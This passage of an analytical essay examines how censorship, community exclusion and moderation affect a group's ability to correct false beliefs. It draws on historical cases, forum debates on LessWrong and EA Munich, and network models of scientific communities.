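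Research on real forums provides similar evidence. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviewed Justin Huang, a marketing professor who had studied over a hundred Reddit communities with two colleagues. Huang's team found that the volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments from the other side of politics. But Jiang and colleagues, in *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, found no such bias on YouTube. After they allowed for hate speech and extremeness, comments were equally likely to disappear from under left-leaning and right-leaning videos. The two findings are compatible because Huang's team compared the politics of comments with the politics of their moderators, whereas Jiang's team compared left-leaning videos with right-leaning ones, so biases on each side could cancel out.

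### Losing the people who object

Suppression can also change who belongs to a community. In *The Kolmogorov option*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) asks what someone should do if she sees through an orthodoxy that she can't safely challenge. His model is the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who said hardly anything in public against the regime while he did great mathematics, founded schools for gifted children and quietly protected Jewish researchers. Aaronson recommends building "fortresses of truth" in subjects that the authorities don't care about, and waiting until the orthodoxy is weak enough for its critics to bring it down together. He admits that this may not happen in their lifetimes, and that Kolmogorov's prudence had a dark side. In 1936 Kolmogorov testified against his own former mentor, by many accounts because the police were blackmailing him over a relationship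 with another man.

Aaronson thinks lone critics achieve little because most authorities have come to regard dissent as a sin. In his view, these authorities see a critic with good evidence as an especially cunning deceiver, so they punish her more harshly the better her case is. If he is right, suppression does more damage than the model implies, because the model weights all criticism equally. A community that silences the best fifth of its critics loses much more than a fifth of its capacity to correct errors.

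One reader replied to Aaronson that Galileo could wait because nobody would die from believing the wrong astronomy, whereas many people died because of the doctrines of the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko. This is a reasonable objection to treating patience as a general rule, but it counts against waiting only if a protest would have had some chance of working.

In *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that all the world's authorities decree, for no good reason, that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing depends on this, and even meteorologists don't much mind. A sensible scientist would surely repeat the slogan and get on with her work.

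The authorities can't admit that they are asking people to pretend, so they have to say that they love the truth and have discovered that thunder comes before lightning. Some people will take them at their word. Alexander gives the example of the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who wrote to Stalin's government to explain that it was running the economy badly. Historians are not sure how he survived.

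In the parable, the people most likely to write such letters are those who can't leave an inconsistency alone. The authorities punish these people first, then notice that the best teachers produce the most heretics, so they dismiss those teachers and promote ones who teach by rote. Opinions that happen to be common among the heretics also become disreputable. Professorships go to careerists willing to swear on television that sound travels faster than light.

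Cautious people who know the official view is false could warn the young, but a warning would reveal their own disbelief, and a student might report them. So they pretend to agree, which is called preference falsification, and newcomers can't tell that anyone doubts the official view. Alexander says Kolmogorov's approach is harmless only if everybody knows that the orthodoxy is false and knows that everybody else knows it. He doesn't reject the approach, but he thinks people who adopt it should also build a "whisper network" that tells curious newcomers which subjects are dangerous. He hopes such networks might eventually give people the confidence to speak openly.

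In the first comment below the parable, a reader called hnau pointed out that the lightning claim is useless and that anyone can check it by watching a storm. Neither is true of Stalinist communism or medieval theology. This weakens the parable in one respect, because if an orthodoxy is hard to check, fewer people will discover that it is wrong, so the authorities will have fewer heretics to punish and schools will suffer less. But the error may also last longer, and powerful people will defend the orthodoxy more energetically if it is useful to them. hnau also suggested that a silly claim might be useful for detecting disloyalty, since anybody who refuses to repeat it is probably disloyal in other ways.

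Alexander also makes his argument easier by having every government and church adopt the decree on the same day. That removes the outsiders Peirce expected correction to come from. If only one country insisted that thunder came first, its heretics could emigrate and its textbooks would look ridiculous abroad.

People may also leave without anyone punishing them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, compares a group to a cloud of atoms in a trap. The fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. He thinks that when a group suffers an embarrassment, the doubters leave first. The average member is then more fanatical, even if nobody has changed their mind. The remaining members also hear fewer objections, which may make them more extreme.

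The model easily reproduces this. Suppose that 45 of a community's 100 members hold a false belief. That is below the tipping point of 60 per cent, so open discussion will correct it. If 30 of the critics leave in frustration, believers make up 45 of the remaining 70 members, or 64 per cent, and the belief will take over even though its supporters have not yet persuaded anyone.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings. A few left-wing members kept insulting the libertarians, most of whom quit or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. He advises putting up with a dissenter until well after expelling him seems justified. If a group expels its most extreme critic, a more moderate member becomes the new oddball. Yudkowsky makes exceptions for spam, trolls, and well-meaning people who lack the knowledge to take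 part in a technical discussion. He adds that his theory of moderation may not have served him very well in practice.

Later research has weakened his historical evidence. He starts from the claim that cults often come back stronger after a failed prophecy, and he mentions *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book about a Chicago group that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a flood. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined newly unsealed papers from one of the book's authors. He found that the group had dissolved after the prophecy failed and that its leader had recanted. One of the researchers had posed as a spiritual authority and pressured members on the crucial night. Later studies of other groups also found that failed prophecies usually reduced members' enthusiasm or recruiting. Kelly points out that scholars tend to study the cults that survive, because defunct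 ones are harder to find.

This is consistent with doubters leaving first, but it suggests that when they do, the group often shrinks or collapses and its beliefs do not spread. The people who leave can also voice their objections elsewhere, so a forum that loses its moderate members may do little harm to the wider society, which still has them. The loss is more serious if the community is a whole country or profession that people can't easily leave without giving up their work.

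Italy after the Reformation was nearer to that case. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) checked which scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 had books on the Church's lists of forbidden works. They measured a scholar's quality by counting his publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues. In the sixteenth century, the censored scholars were much better on average than the others. The gap then shrank, and the Church censored a smaller share of scholars.

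This fits Alexander's claim that suppression falls hardest on the best people. But the best authors might have appeared on the lists because censors were more likely to notice them. Blasutto and de la Croix say the gap may have shrunk because good authors switched to safer subjects, the Church changed its policy, or both.

To estimate the total effect, they built a model in which each generation takes its ideas from the books that the previous one left behind. When the Church bans a good unorthodox book, the next generation has less to build on, so unorthodox work becomes less attractive and fewer people choose it. In their simulations, censoring only 18 per cent of unorthodox books reduced the share of unorthodox authors from 52 per cent in 1470–1550 to 29 per cent in 1680–1750. They conclude that average output per scholar (on a logarithmic scale) would have been 43 per cent higher without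 censorship, compared with 12 per cent higher if Italian incomes had not fallen.

About half of the loss from censorship came from talented people moving into work the Church allowed. Aaronson advises individuals to do something similar, and that may well be the right choice for each of them. But judging by the Italian estimates, the loss is large when a whole generation does it. These estimates depend on the model as well as the data, and they measure how much scholars published rather than how much of it was true. Still, the ideas the Church tried to stop included atomism and the Earth's motion around the Sun.

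### Whether a community can start again

In August 2020 the organisers of an effective altruism group in Munich cancelled an online talk by the economist Robin Hanson. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Hanson was going to discuss tort law reform with 25 to 30 people. EA Munich (2020) explained publicly that the organisers had learned after inviting him that many people found his writing on rape and on the "redistribution" of sex offensive. Six organisers voted to cancel, one voted against and one was neutral.

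They worried that they would not be able to moderate a heated meeting and that newcomers would associate Hanson's remarks with effective altruism. They also feared that statements like his might revive misogyny, even if he did not intend it. None of this depended on whether he was right about tort law, so the decision was not circular in the way that Quinn's was. But the audience still did not hear what he had to say about tort law. When a community excludes speakers for their opinions on one subject, it also loses some of what they know about others.

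Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often about the movement, saw the cancellation as a warning. He argued that universities, newspapers, publishers, museums and technology companies had come to punish people for their opinions, even though many of their members had once supported free speech. Those members would presumably have acted if they had seen a clear trend, so it must have become clear only when it was too late. Aaron Gertler, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought the movement was more likely to fail through slow growth. Wei Dai answered that a movement that grows too slowly can keep trying new approaches until one works, but that if it lets people police speech it may not get a second chance.

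Gertler replied that he saw a few isolated incidents and no trend. He found many of the stories from universities horrifying, but pointed out that people now share far more information than they used to, so they would hear more such stories even if nothing had changed. He also wondered how many professors in the 1950s would have said they had to hide their views on the taboo subjects of their day.

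Gertler was right that anecdotes can't establish a trend, and the Munich case was a mild one. The organisers linked to a recording of an earlier talk by Hanson on the same proposal, published their own mistakes and arranged a discussion of "cancel culture" in place of the event. But Wei Dai's argument was about what to do before anyone can establish a trend. It makes sense to guard against permanent damage on weaker evidence than repairable damage would require. His argument is weak because it assumes that this damage is permanent. He inferred this from the institutions he thought had succumbed, and none of them had had long to recover.

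In the model, a community might miss its chance to correct an error. In one case, half the members start with a false belief, and believers silence critics in proportion to their own numbers. After four periods, just under 60 per cent hold the belief. If the community lifts every restriction then, open criticism will still reverse the spread, though very slowly. One period later the share is 63 per cent, and lifting the restrictions no longer helps. Before that, members would have seen only a gradual drift from 50 to 60 per cent, which many might not have considered a trend. However, the model has a fixed membership and no outside world. Real communities recruit newcomers who have not learned what they are supposed to believe, and even a few extra critics could bring a share of 63 per cent back below the tipping point.

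The longest-lasting damage in these studies followed persecutions in imperial China, where officials targeted people they suspected of disloyal writings or attitudes. Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, found that after the authorities persecuted scholar-officials, fewer people in the affected places sat the civil service examinations. They argue that this could have reduced basic education, and they found lower literacy in those places in the 1982 census. In a working paper, *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, Xue and Koyama (2019) studied persecutions between 1661 and 1788. They estimate that the number of local charities in an average affected prefecture fell by 38 per cent, and they report that people in such places still trust others less.

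The finding about examinees supports Alexander's fear for the institutions that train people, and the census result suggests that the harm can last for about two centuries. The long-run comparisons are less secure than the short-run ones, because other events in China between 1788 and 1982 could have affected some prefectures more than others. The penalties were also far more frightening than a cancelled talk. Fewer educated people and less trust would make any error harder to correct, but neither paper measured whether the beliefs the emperors were protecting lasted longer where persecution had been worse.

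## The case for keeping some discussion out

Most people who defend limits on discussion want narrow ones rather than anything like an imperial persecution. They want a scientist to think about whom she tells about her findings, a forum to delete bad comments, or a university to be selective about its speakers. They believe that critics can still find and correct mistakes under these limits. Some also believe that having no limits at all makes mistakes harder to correct.

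### Choosing an audience

In *Appeals to Consequences*, Kaufman (2019) offers a harder example than Taylor's puppy charity. A researcher runs a small study of a new infant vaccine and finds more autism among the children who received it. Other scientists may confirm the result, and doctors will then abandon the vaccine, or they may fail to replicate it and work out what went wrong. But newspapers may instead announce that scientists have finally admitted that vaccines cause autism, parents may refuse unrelated vaccines, and people may die of measles.

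Kaufman wants to keep the first two outcomes possible and avoid the third. He thinks the researcher should tell her colleagues, alert the regulator and seek money for a larger study, but not go to the press. More generally, he thinks people should talk freely among friends and colleagues, and take more care as the audience grows and shares less of their background. He adds that most people can say whatever they like in a public post if they make it long-winded, boring or informal enough.

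This objection would still hold if the critic were right, unlike Quinn's first objection to criticising the charity. Even if the new vaccine does cause autism, a careless headline would put parents off other vaccines that don't. The advice also still lets almost everyone who could check the finding see it.

A small study like this is quite likely to be wrong. Suppose that one new vaccine in a hundred had such an effect, that a small study would detect it half the time, and that 5 per cent of studies of harmless vaccines would give a false alarm. Out of 1,000 studies, about 5 would find a real effect and about 50 would give a false alarm, so about one alarm in eleven would be correct. With these invented numbers, waiting for a second study would usually prevent a false scare.

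Kaufman's advice to keep alarming claims among specialists depends on the specialists doing their job and not being punished for discussing those claims. If the regulator ignores the researcher, or her colleagues are afraid to repeat the study, she has nobody left to tell except the public, and Kaufman doesn't say how long she should wait. Li Wenliang did roughly what Kaufman recommends when he warned a private group of fellow doctors, and the police reprimanded him anyway.

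### Keeping a forum worth reading

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, argues that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins and the discussion gets a little worse. A fairly articulate fool does more damage, because the older members feel obliged to correct him and he comes to dominate the conversation. Fewer good people join. A second fool arrives, and the two start talking to each other. The members with the highest standards, who also have the best alternatives, then leave.

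In Yudkowsky's view, moderators let this happen because they have picked up a horror of censorship from academics. He thinks academics can safely hold that attitude because universities already keep almost everyone out. Students pay thousands of dollars to enter and fear their professors' grades, and nobody expects a janitor to speak at a colloquium. Anyone can join a discussion on the internet, so a moderator who waits until she is certain will act too late. He guesses that when members hesitate to downvote a comment for fear of groupthink, the comment deserves the downvote at least nine times in ten.

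He gives no figures and relies on his memory of forums that declined. His advice is also in tension with his earlier essay on evaporative cooling, where he warned groups against expelling dissenters too soon. A group can follow both pieces of advice if it can tell fools from dissenters. But articulate fools and able critics both provoke a lot of replies, and members who are tired of replying may not tell them apart.

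The argument is right that some speech neither spreads the error nor corrects it but wastes everyone's time, and the model in the first section left this out. Suppose pointless comments take up enough attention to reduce the strength of criticism (c) from 0.25 to 0.20, while the error spreads as fast as before (g = 0.10). The tipping point drops from 0.60 to 0.50. If moderators then delete all the pointless comments, and a tenth of the real criticism by mistake, the tipping point recovers to about 0.56. The forum would be worse off than with no moderation only if they deleted more than a fifth of the criticism.

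Huemer, who opposes most suppression, agrees that private forums should usually delete personal insults. He makes exceptions for attacks on the character of politicians, which voters may need to hear, and for generalisations about a group that some of its members find insulting. A rule against insults still lets people make any claim, provided they make it politely. But the rule depends on fair-minded moderators, and the abortion experiment suggests that strong partisans are unlikely to be fair.

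Yudkowsky does not worry much about bad moderators. He says that a community with really abusive ones is probably not worth saving, and that members can leave. Being able to leave is a reasonable safeguard on a mailing list, because members can start another one.

### Withholding evidence from a jury

In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that people sometimes reach the truth more reliably if others withhold evidence from them without asking. He called this practice epistemic paternalism. He rejected the principle, quoted by Joshi (2025) in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, that if you control the evidence on a question someone else has to decide, you should give her everything relevant that you can provide at negligible cost.

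Judges routinely keep jurors from hearing hearsay, the defendant's past crimes and some testimony about his character. Such evidence may be relevant, but jurors might give it far too much weight. Trials, which Goldman and Cox compared favourably with a free market in ideas, therefore rely on excluding evidence as well as on argument.

When courts keep evidence from jurors, they take precautions that most censors don't. The lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it, and a higher court can overrule her. She applies rules that existed before anyone knew which defendant they would help. The jurors are free to learn about the excluded evidence after the trial.

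Public debate has few of these protections, and people use what they learn there to think about many questions. Joshi argues that withholding evidence on one question can therefore distort people's reasoning about others. Suppose a health agency conceals that a vaccine often causes a fever, because it fears parents will refuse it. A parent whose child develops a fever may then blame an infection. If he discovers the truth, he may stop believing the agency about other vaccines. To foresee these effects, the agency would need to know a great deal about what else parents believe. Joshi doesn't rule out paternalism, but he thinks the people who practise it are rarely in a good enough position to justify it.

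### What an invitation tells people

The philosopher Neil Levy (2019) argues in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* that defenders of open debate have overlooked higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how somebody formed a belief rather than about its subject. For example, if two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets £34 while the other gets £36, each should become less sure of her answer, although neither has learned anything new about the prices. A university's invitation to speak also provides higher-order evidence, because it gives people a reason to take the speaker seriously, whatever she goes on to say.

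People learn more about a speaker's credibility from an invitation when the venue is selective. Anyone can climb on a soapbox in Hyde Park, so speaking there adds no credibility. Levy gives the example of *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary that claimed root-canal treatment causes cancer. It gained a little credibility by appearing on Netflix and Amazon, which select their films, but would have gained none by appearing on YouTube.

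Levy argues that this evidence is very hard to rebut. If a university invites someone who denies climate change, a reply from the audience may refute her claims about the climate, but the university will still have treated her as worth hearing. The invitation would be weaker evidence if people learned that she was the dean's cousin or had made a large donation. A university that has good reason to think her view is false therefore has a reason not to invite her. In *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, an academic article from the same year, he says that withholding misleading evidence respects the audience's autonomy.

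Levy is right that an invitation is evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it even if no one rebuts it. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the speaker's view is correct, and that the university is four times as likely to invite her if it is. On seeing the poster, he should raise his estimate to about 31 per cent. If he then attends the talk and hears a reply that is ten times as likely to be made if her view is false, his estimate should fall to about 4 per cent, below where he started. Levy's worry therefore applies mostly to students who see the poster and skip the talk.

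The argument also depends on the university being right. If the speaker's view is true, inviting her creates accurate evidence and the objection no longer applies. One reader told Levy that excluded speakers often claim that scholars have misjudged or suppressed the evidence, which is the point in dispute. He answered that people needn't reopen a question whenever somebody disputes it, citing those who deny evolution. That is a fair answer if scholars settled the question by open argument, but it doesn't help a community that settled it by excluding the critics.

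The same reader worried that excluded speakers can pose as brave truth-tellers. Levy conceded that a ban can itself serve as higher-order evidence in the speaker's favour. But he said creationists have sought debates with prominent scientists just so they could say they took part. He thought that which risk is greater is partly an empirical question, and that the answer might vary by issue. It probably also matters whether a venue cancels a talk, as EA Munich did with Robin Hanson's, or never invites the speaker, since hardly anybody notices a missing invitation.

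Xin (2026), in *Not Up for Debate*, adds that experts may have settled a question that the public still disputes. A university that refuses to hear climate sceptics may lead people who share their doubts to distrust academics in general, though Xin acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of this. Xin thinks universities may sometimes do better to answer sceptics in carefully moderated discussions. It helps to have them there in person, because opponents tend to distort a view they dislike when they reconstruct it.

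Xin finds a reason for exclusion, as well as the usual reasons against it, on questions that experts have not settled. A debate can stigmatise the people it is about, so that they stay away or are not believed. In a British government survey, 59 per cent of the trans women who responded had avoided expressing their gender identity for fear of a negative reaction. The survey didn't cover willingness to speak at university debates, so it supports the argument only indirectly. But if Xin is right, a debate open to everyone may still lose the contributions of some of the people best placed to correct the others.

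### The calculator that could not show 13

LessWrong is an internet forum about rationality, and many of its members worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wanted them to keep politically taboo subjects off the public site. Wei Dai had defended political discussion there by citing a big argument in 2009 about giving and taking offence. Hubinger doubted that the argument had helped AI safety and suspected that it had tainted the field. Wei Dai agreed that it had been at least a distraction, but thought it had taught members how to avoid similar quarrels later.

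Zack Davis, another member, replied to Hubinger with a story about a calculator. In a society terrified of the number 13, a manufacturer might make calculators that never produce it. Most sums have other answers, but such a calculator fails at 6 + 7, and therefore also at (6 + 7) + 1, although nobody objects to 14. It can still compute 6 + (7 + 1), so the answer depends on how the user groups the numbers. Davis meant that facts are connected, so a community that avoids one of them will get others wrong that nobody minds discussing. He thought this had already happened in large areas of psychology, sociology, political science and history.

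One commenter answered that the manufacturer could build an ordinary calculator and add a final instruction to display an error message whenever the answer is 13. It would still compute (6 + 7) + 1 correctly. People who wanted cosines would never see the message, because no cosine is 13, and the commenter thought questions about AI were similarly far from the taboo ones. Members could reason without restriction and only decline to publish certain conclusions. If one of those conclusions became very important, they could consult widely and then discuss it.

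This works for someone who reasons alone, but people on a forum build on one another's posts. If one person uses the calculator to add 6 and 7, and a second person needs her answer in order to add 1, the error message stops them both. The problem gets worse as the work takes more steps. If 1 per cent of results are taboo, work that needs 20 results from other people will avoid the taboo about 82 per cent of the time, and work that needs 70 will avoid it only about half the time. Sometimes people can find a way round, such as adding 7 and 1 first.

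The commenter also knew academics who carefully talked around the subject in public but got everything right in private. Davis replied that taxpayers fund universities so that non-experts can have accurate information. An expert's private opinion helps only the people she talks to, and everyone else has to rely on what she and her colleagues publish.

A member called Interstice pointed out that the error message works only if the manufacturer already understands addition. Someone who was still working out the rules from examples, and believed that 6 + 7 was 15, could easily arrive at the wrong theory. Interstice thought we are in that position with human preferences and politics, both of which might matter for AI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo takes a similar view in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he argues that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can significantly improve technical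 work on making AI safe.

But another commenter had looked through The Motte, a separate forum where people from the same circles argued about politics, and thought the community would have been no more wrong about any major issue if nobody had posted there. That was only a quick impression, but it is the right kind of evidence. If avoiding a subject does as much damage as Davis feared, somebody should be able to name a mistake it caused on another subject.

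Davis himself accepted sending political arguments to The Motte, but objected to moving them offline, which he thought Hubinger wanted. People who weren't there can't read or check a conversation that nobody wrote down, he argued.

They also disagreed about who should decide when to break a taboo. The commenter wanted members to consult others first, because the one who goes ahead alone is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Davis accepted this reasoning for dangerous technology. For ordinary political opinions, he suspected that people used it to enforce conformity, and he suggested that it might instead favor speaking out. If everyone would gain from breaking a silence but the first to speak would suffer for it, then whoever speaks first has probably underestimated the harm to himself, and perhaps the others should let him. Davis admitted that he badly wanted this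 to be true and had not done the mathematics.

### Five posts a year

The argument resumed in 2021, after a LessWrong member reviewed *The Bell Curve*. In that 1994 book, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that differences in intelligence explain much about how Americans fare in life. The book is notorious for its discussion of average differences between races, which the review also covered.

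One member wanted the forum to ban posts about the book. The member thought the review carried a greater risk of public backlash than anything else they had seen there, and that a backlash would make it harder to attract AI safety researchers. They estimated that the forum would lose fewer than five posts a year to the ban, far less than it already lost to its norm against discussing politics.

Their main opponent considered this a definite loss, accepted to avoid a speculative harm, and expected the ban to hurt recruitment rather than help it. People who are good at thinking about AI risk tend to be sceptical and argumentative, and they may first come to the forum because they are fed up with taboos elsewhere. If they find the same taboos there, they may leave before they become interested in AI. The member who proposed the ban had stayed for the quality of the discussion and didn't much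 care which subjects it covered. A third member had been attracted by the openness. The opponent suggested asking former and occasional members what had put them off, which would have been more useful than three people's recollections. The opponent was willing to accept more restrictions if the answers showed that offensive posts were keeping many people away.

A member who posted as steven0461 defended the ban on different grounds. He argued that on a very controversial subject, responsible people with unpopular views will keep quiet to protect the group's reputation, so a discussion that looks open is a sham. Readers may mistake the result for the community's honest judgement. If the forum openly refuses to discuss the subject, nobody can make that mistake, and members can get their opinions elsewhere, as they do on many other subjects.

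A critic replied that a campaign manager can mislead readers by publishing a candidate's genuine answers to a questionnaire but leaving out the one that looks bad. steven0461 thought this case was different because the manager hides only what hurts his side, whereas the forum would close the whole subject and say so. I think he was right about the subject itself, but his reply does less to address the critic's concern that a gap on one subject can affect people's reasoning on others.

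They also argued about whether giving way would encourage more demands. One commenter said that if people can close a subject by taking offence, they can close any subject. steven0461 replied that the offended public is like Godzilla, who flattens buildings by reflex and can't be bargained with. He added that people learn from society at large whether taking offence works, so one small forum's choice would hardly affect how often people threatened that forum in future. The commenter compared giving way to paying criminals who have encrypted a company's files, which may be the company's best option but helps make the crime profitable. Italian scholars who moved to safer subjects under Church censorship faced a similar problem.

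### Where compromise is possible

These proposals restrict discussion in quite different ways. The table compares them with what the Wuhan police did.

| Restriction | What it keeps out | When people decide | Where the speech can still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's vaccine study | An early finding | Before the researcher speaks | Colleagues, funders and the regulator |
| Evidence withheld from a jury | Certain kinds of evidence | Under existing rules | The lawyers and higher courts |
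| Levy's refusal to invite | A viewpoint judged false | Speaker by speaker | Other venues |
| Hubinger's rule on politics | Taboo topics | In advance | Private conversation |
| The ban on *The Bell Curve* | One book | After a member has reviewed it | Other websites |
| The reprimand of Li Wenliang | A warning judged false | After he has sent it | Nowhere safe |

A topic ban depends less than a viewpoint ban on the censor being right, because it excludes both sides. In practice, the two kinds of ban differ less than this suggests. The ban on *The Bell Curve* would have removed hostile reviews along with friendly ones, but its supporters chose that book because one set of opinions about it causes trouble. And if most members already hold a false belief about a subject, banning the subject protects the belief.

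It also matters whether a community sets its rules in advance or lets people object in the middle of an argument. Taylor's characters chose to set rules in advance, as courts do. Huemer explains that if people can stop an argument by saying it harms them, more of them will say so, and nobody can easily prove them wrong. The tactic will work best for those who have influence with whoever is in charge. A published rule also lets outsiders see which subjects are excluded, so they know not to read anything into the community's silence on them. But the rule can become outdated, since a subject that is safe to discuss today may become political later. One LessWrong commenter noted that AI safety had been a political subject before it became mainstream, and could be again.

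A ban in one venue does much less harm than the same ban everywhere. Messina (2023), in *New Directions in the Ethics and Politics of Speech*, summarises an argument by two philosophers, both called Andrew Cohen, that social media companies do censor people but are usually entitled to, because owners may decide who uses their property. The argument doesn't address how such censorship affects the correction of errors. In the same volume, the philosopher Ryan Muldoon thinks a single marketplace of ideas tends to crowd out minority views, while many separate ones tend to become polarised. He suggests that people should belong to several groups at once, and that members of small groups should take their findings back to the wider public. Sending political arguments to a separate forum is therefore fairly safe if some people read both forums and report what they learn, but much less safe if the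 two groups stop talking.

Huemer has further reasons for allowing forums to suppress lies but not sincere opinions. He argues that deleting a liar's posts won't make the liar more entrenched, because the liar never believed them. A forum that tolerates lying may also teach its members that lying is acceptable. Huemer would give people the benefit of the doubt when their sincerity is unclear. He would also leave up material that is merely misleading, because he thinks most political writing is misleading and a ban would turn every debate into a fight over whom to silence.

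He extends this protection to sincere white supremacists, because some of them do change their minds. Derek Black, whose father had been a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, gave up white nationalism after a year or two of dinners and arguments with fellow students. The Black musician Daryl Davis says he directly caused 40 to 60 people to leave the Klan. These cases show that persuasion is possible through long personal acquaintance, but they are little evidence of what happens when a forum lets white supremacists post to strangers.

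Under Huemer's rule, the police should have left Li Wenliang alone, since he believed what he wrote. The rule is harder to apply to a lie that has already spread. Whoever invented the QAnon story presumably knew it was false, but many people who repeat it believe it. Huemer approves of Facebook and Twitter banning QAnon content, so he seems to judge a claim by the honesty of the person who started it. Moderators have no way of finding out who started most rumours.

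## Whether open discussion favours true beliefs

The value of these restrictions depends partly on how well people correct one another when everyone is free to speak. The strength of criticism (c) was an assumption in the first section's model. Other models derive it from how people gather and share evidence, and researchers have measured it in laboratories and on social media.

### Choosing between two treatments

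Many philosophers who model scientific communities start from a design by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, a paper of 2007, applied it to science. In a medical version, it works as follows:

1. Doctors can use treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, or a new treatment, B. In fact B works slightly more often, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A.
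2. Each doctor starts with a random credence, which is how likely she thinks it is that B is better.
3. In each round, she gives a fixed number of patients whichever treatment she thinks is better, and counts the successes.
4. She revises her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence. She uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
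5. The doctors repeat this until all of them use A, or all of them are almost certain that B is better.

Treating patients with A teaches nobody anything about B. If every doctor gives up on B, they will never discover their mistake.

Zollman gives an example in which four researchers put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. The last two therefore test it. The treatment really is better, but each test has a 40 per cent chance of a discouraging result, compared with 60 per cent if it were worse. The table shows what happens if all four see both results. Zollman describes the top row, and the others follow from his numbers.

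| Results of the two tests | Chance | What the researchers do next |
|---|---|---|
| Both discouraging | 16% | All four use the old treatment |
| One of each | 48% | The same two keep testing the new one |
| Both encouraging | 36% | All four use the new treatment |

In the top row, even the most optimistic researcher's credence falls from 66 to 46 per cent, so she stops testing the treatment. If she had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 56 per cent and she would have tested the treatment again. The group abandons a better treatment because its members shared their results.

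Zollman ran 10,000 simulations of each network he studied. Simulated doctors arranged in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbours, found the better treatment more often than doctors who all heard from one another, but they took much longer. A run of misleading results reaches everyone at once in a well-connected group, but it affects only a few doctors in a ring, so the others keep collecting evidence.

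Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard. Zollman had assumed that treatment B works 50.1 per cent of the time. When they raised this to 51 per cent, in groups of ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group fell below two percentage points. At 52.5 per cent it vanished. The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1 per cent, fully connected groups found the better treatment in 99.12 per cent of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Rings found it every time but needed 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as many.

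Experiments give the effect some support. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) reviews studies in which people in small networks searched for the best of many possible solutions, and sometimes did better when they saw less of one another's work. Rosenstock and her colleagues think there are better remedies, such as researchers who keep investigating both options, or a minimum amount of evidence a community must collect before abandoning one.

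This gives suppression very little support. The ring works because it limits the spread of all results, encouraging or discouraging, and leaves everyone free to test B. A ban on B would immediately stop those tests, which in an open group happens only through bad luck. The only lasting mistake an open group can make in this model is to abandon a new treatment that is better. It can't settle on one that is worse, because using it keeps producing evidence against it. A few stubborn people protect the group from abandoning a good treatment by using it after everyone else has stopped, and a community that punishes dissent is likely to lose those people first.

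### Hearing conclusions without evidence

The doctors share their data, but in many real discussions people hear only each other's conclusions, and this can mislead a whole group even if everyone is honest and rational. Zollman's review illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. She knows that the first person drew at least two reds, which cancels out her own draw. The second announcement tips her towards red, so she says red as well. Everyone after her reasons the same way, even if most of them draw blue.

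Economists call this an information cascade. When experimenters pay people to play such games, groups waste much of their information, roughly as the theory predicts. Some players announce what their own draw suggests regardless of what others have said, which helps the players after them. Cascades can happen without censorship, and silencing some of the players would not prevent them. The players would do much better if they announced which marble they drew instead of what they concluded.

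People may also share data and hide their conclusions. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated sixteen scientists who started out undecided between oxygen and phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things released. Eight observed how much gas a burning material took up, which both theories predicted equally well. The other eight observed the material's change in mass, which only the oxygen theory predicted correctly. When the scientists exchanged only their predictions under each theory, those who observed gas came to favour phlogiston and those who observed mass came to favour oxygen. When they also told one another how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

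This worked because the strength of a scientist's support summed up all the evidence she had seen, whereas someone who just says "red" reveals much less. If a community let its members publish technical results but punished them for saying which theory they believed, it would resemble the version in which the scientists ended up divided.

### Misleading people with true results

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies met to plan a response to evidence that smoking caused cancer. In 1954 the research committee they set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising the studies that suited the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used the treatment model to test whether such selective emphasis could work even if every study was genuine.

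They added policy makers, who do no research and start out doubtful about B. Each policy maker hears from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who looks through all the scientists' results and passes on only those in which B did badly. The propagandist never lies and has no influence on the scientists. In many of the simulations, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

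The propagandist depends on small studies. If B works 55 per cent of the time, chance alone will make some studies suggest that it works less than half the time:

| Patients in each study | Studies that wrongly favour A |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% |

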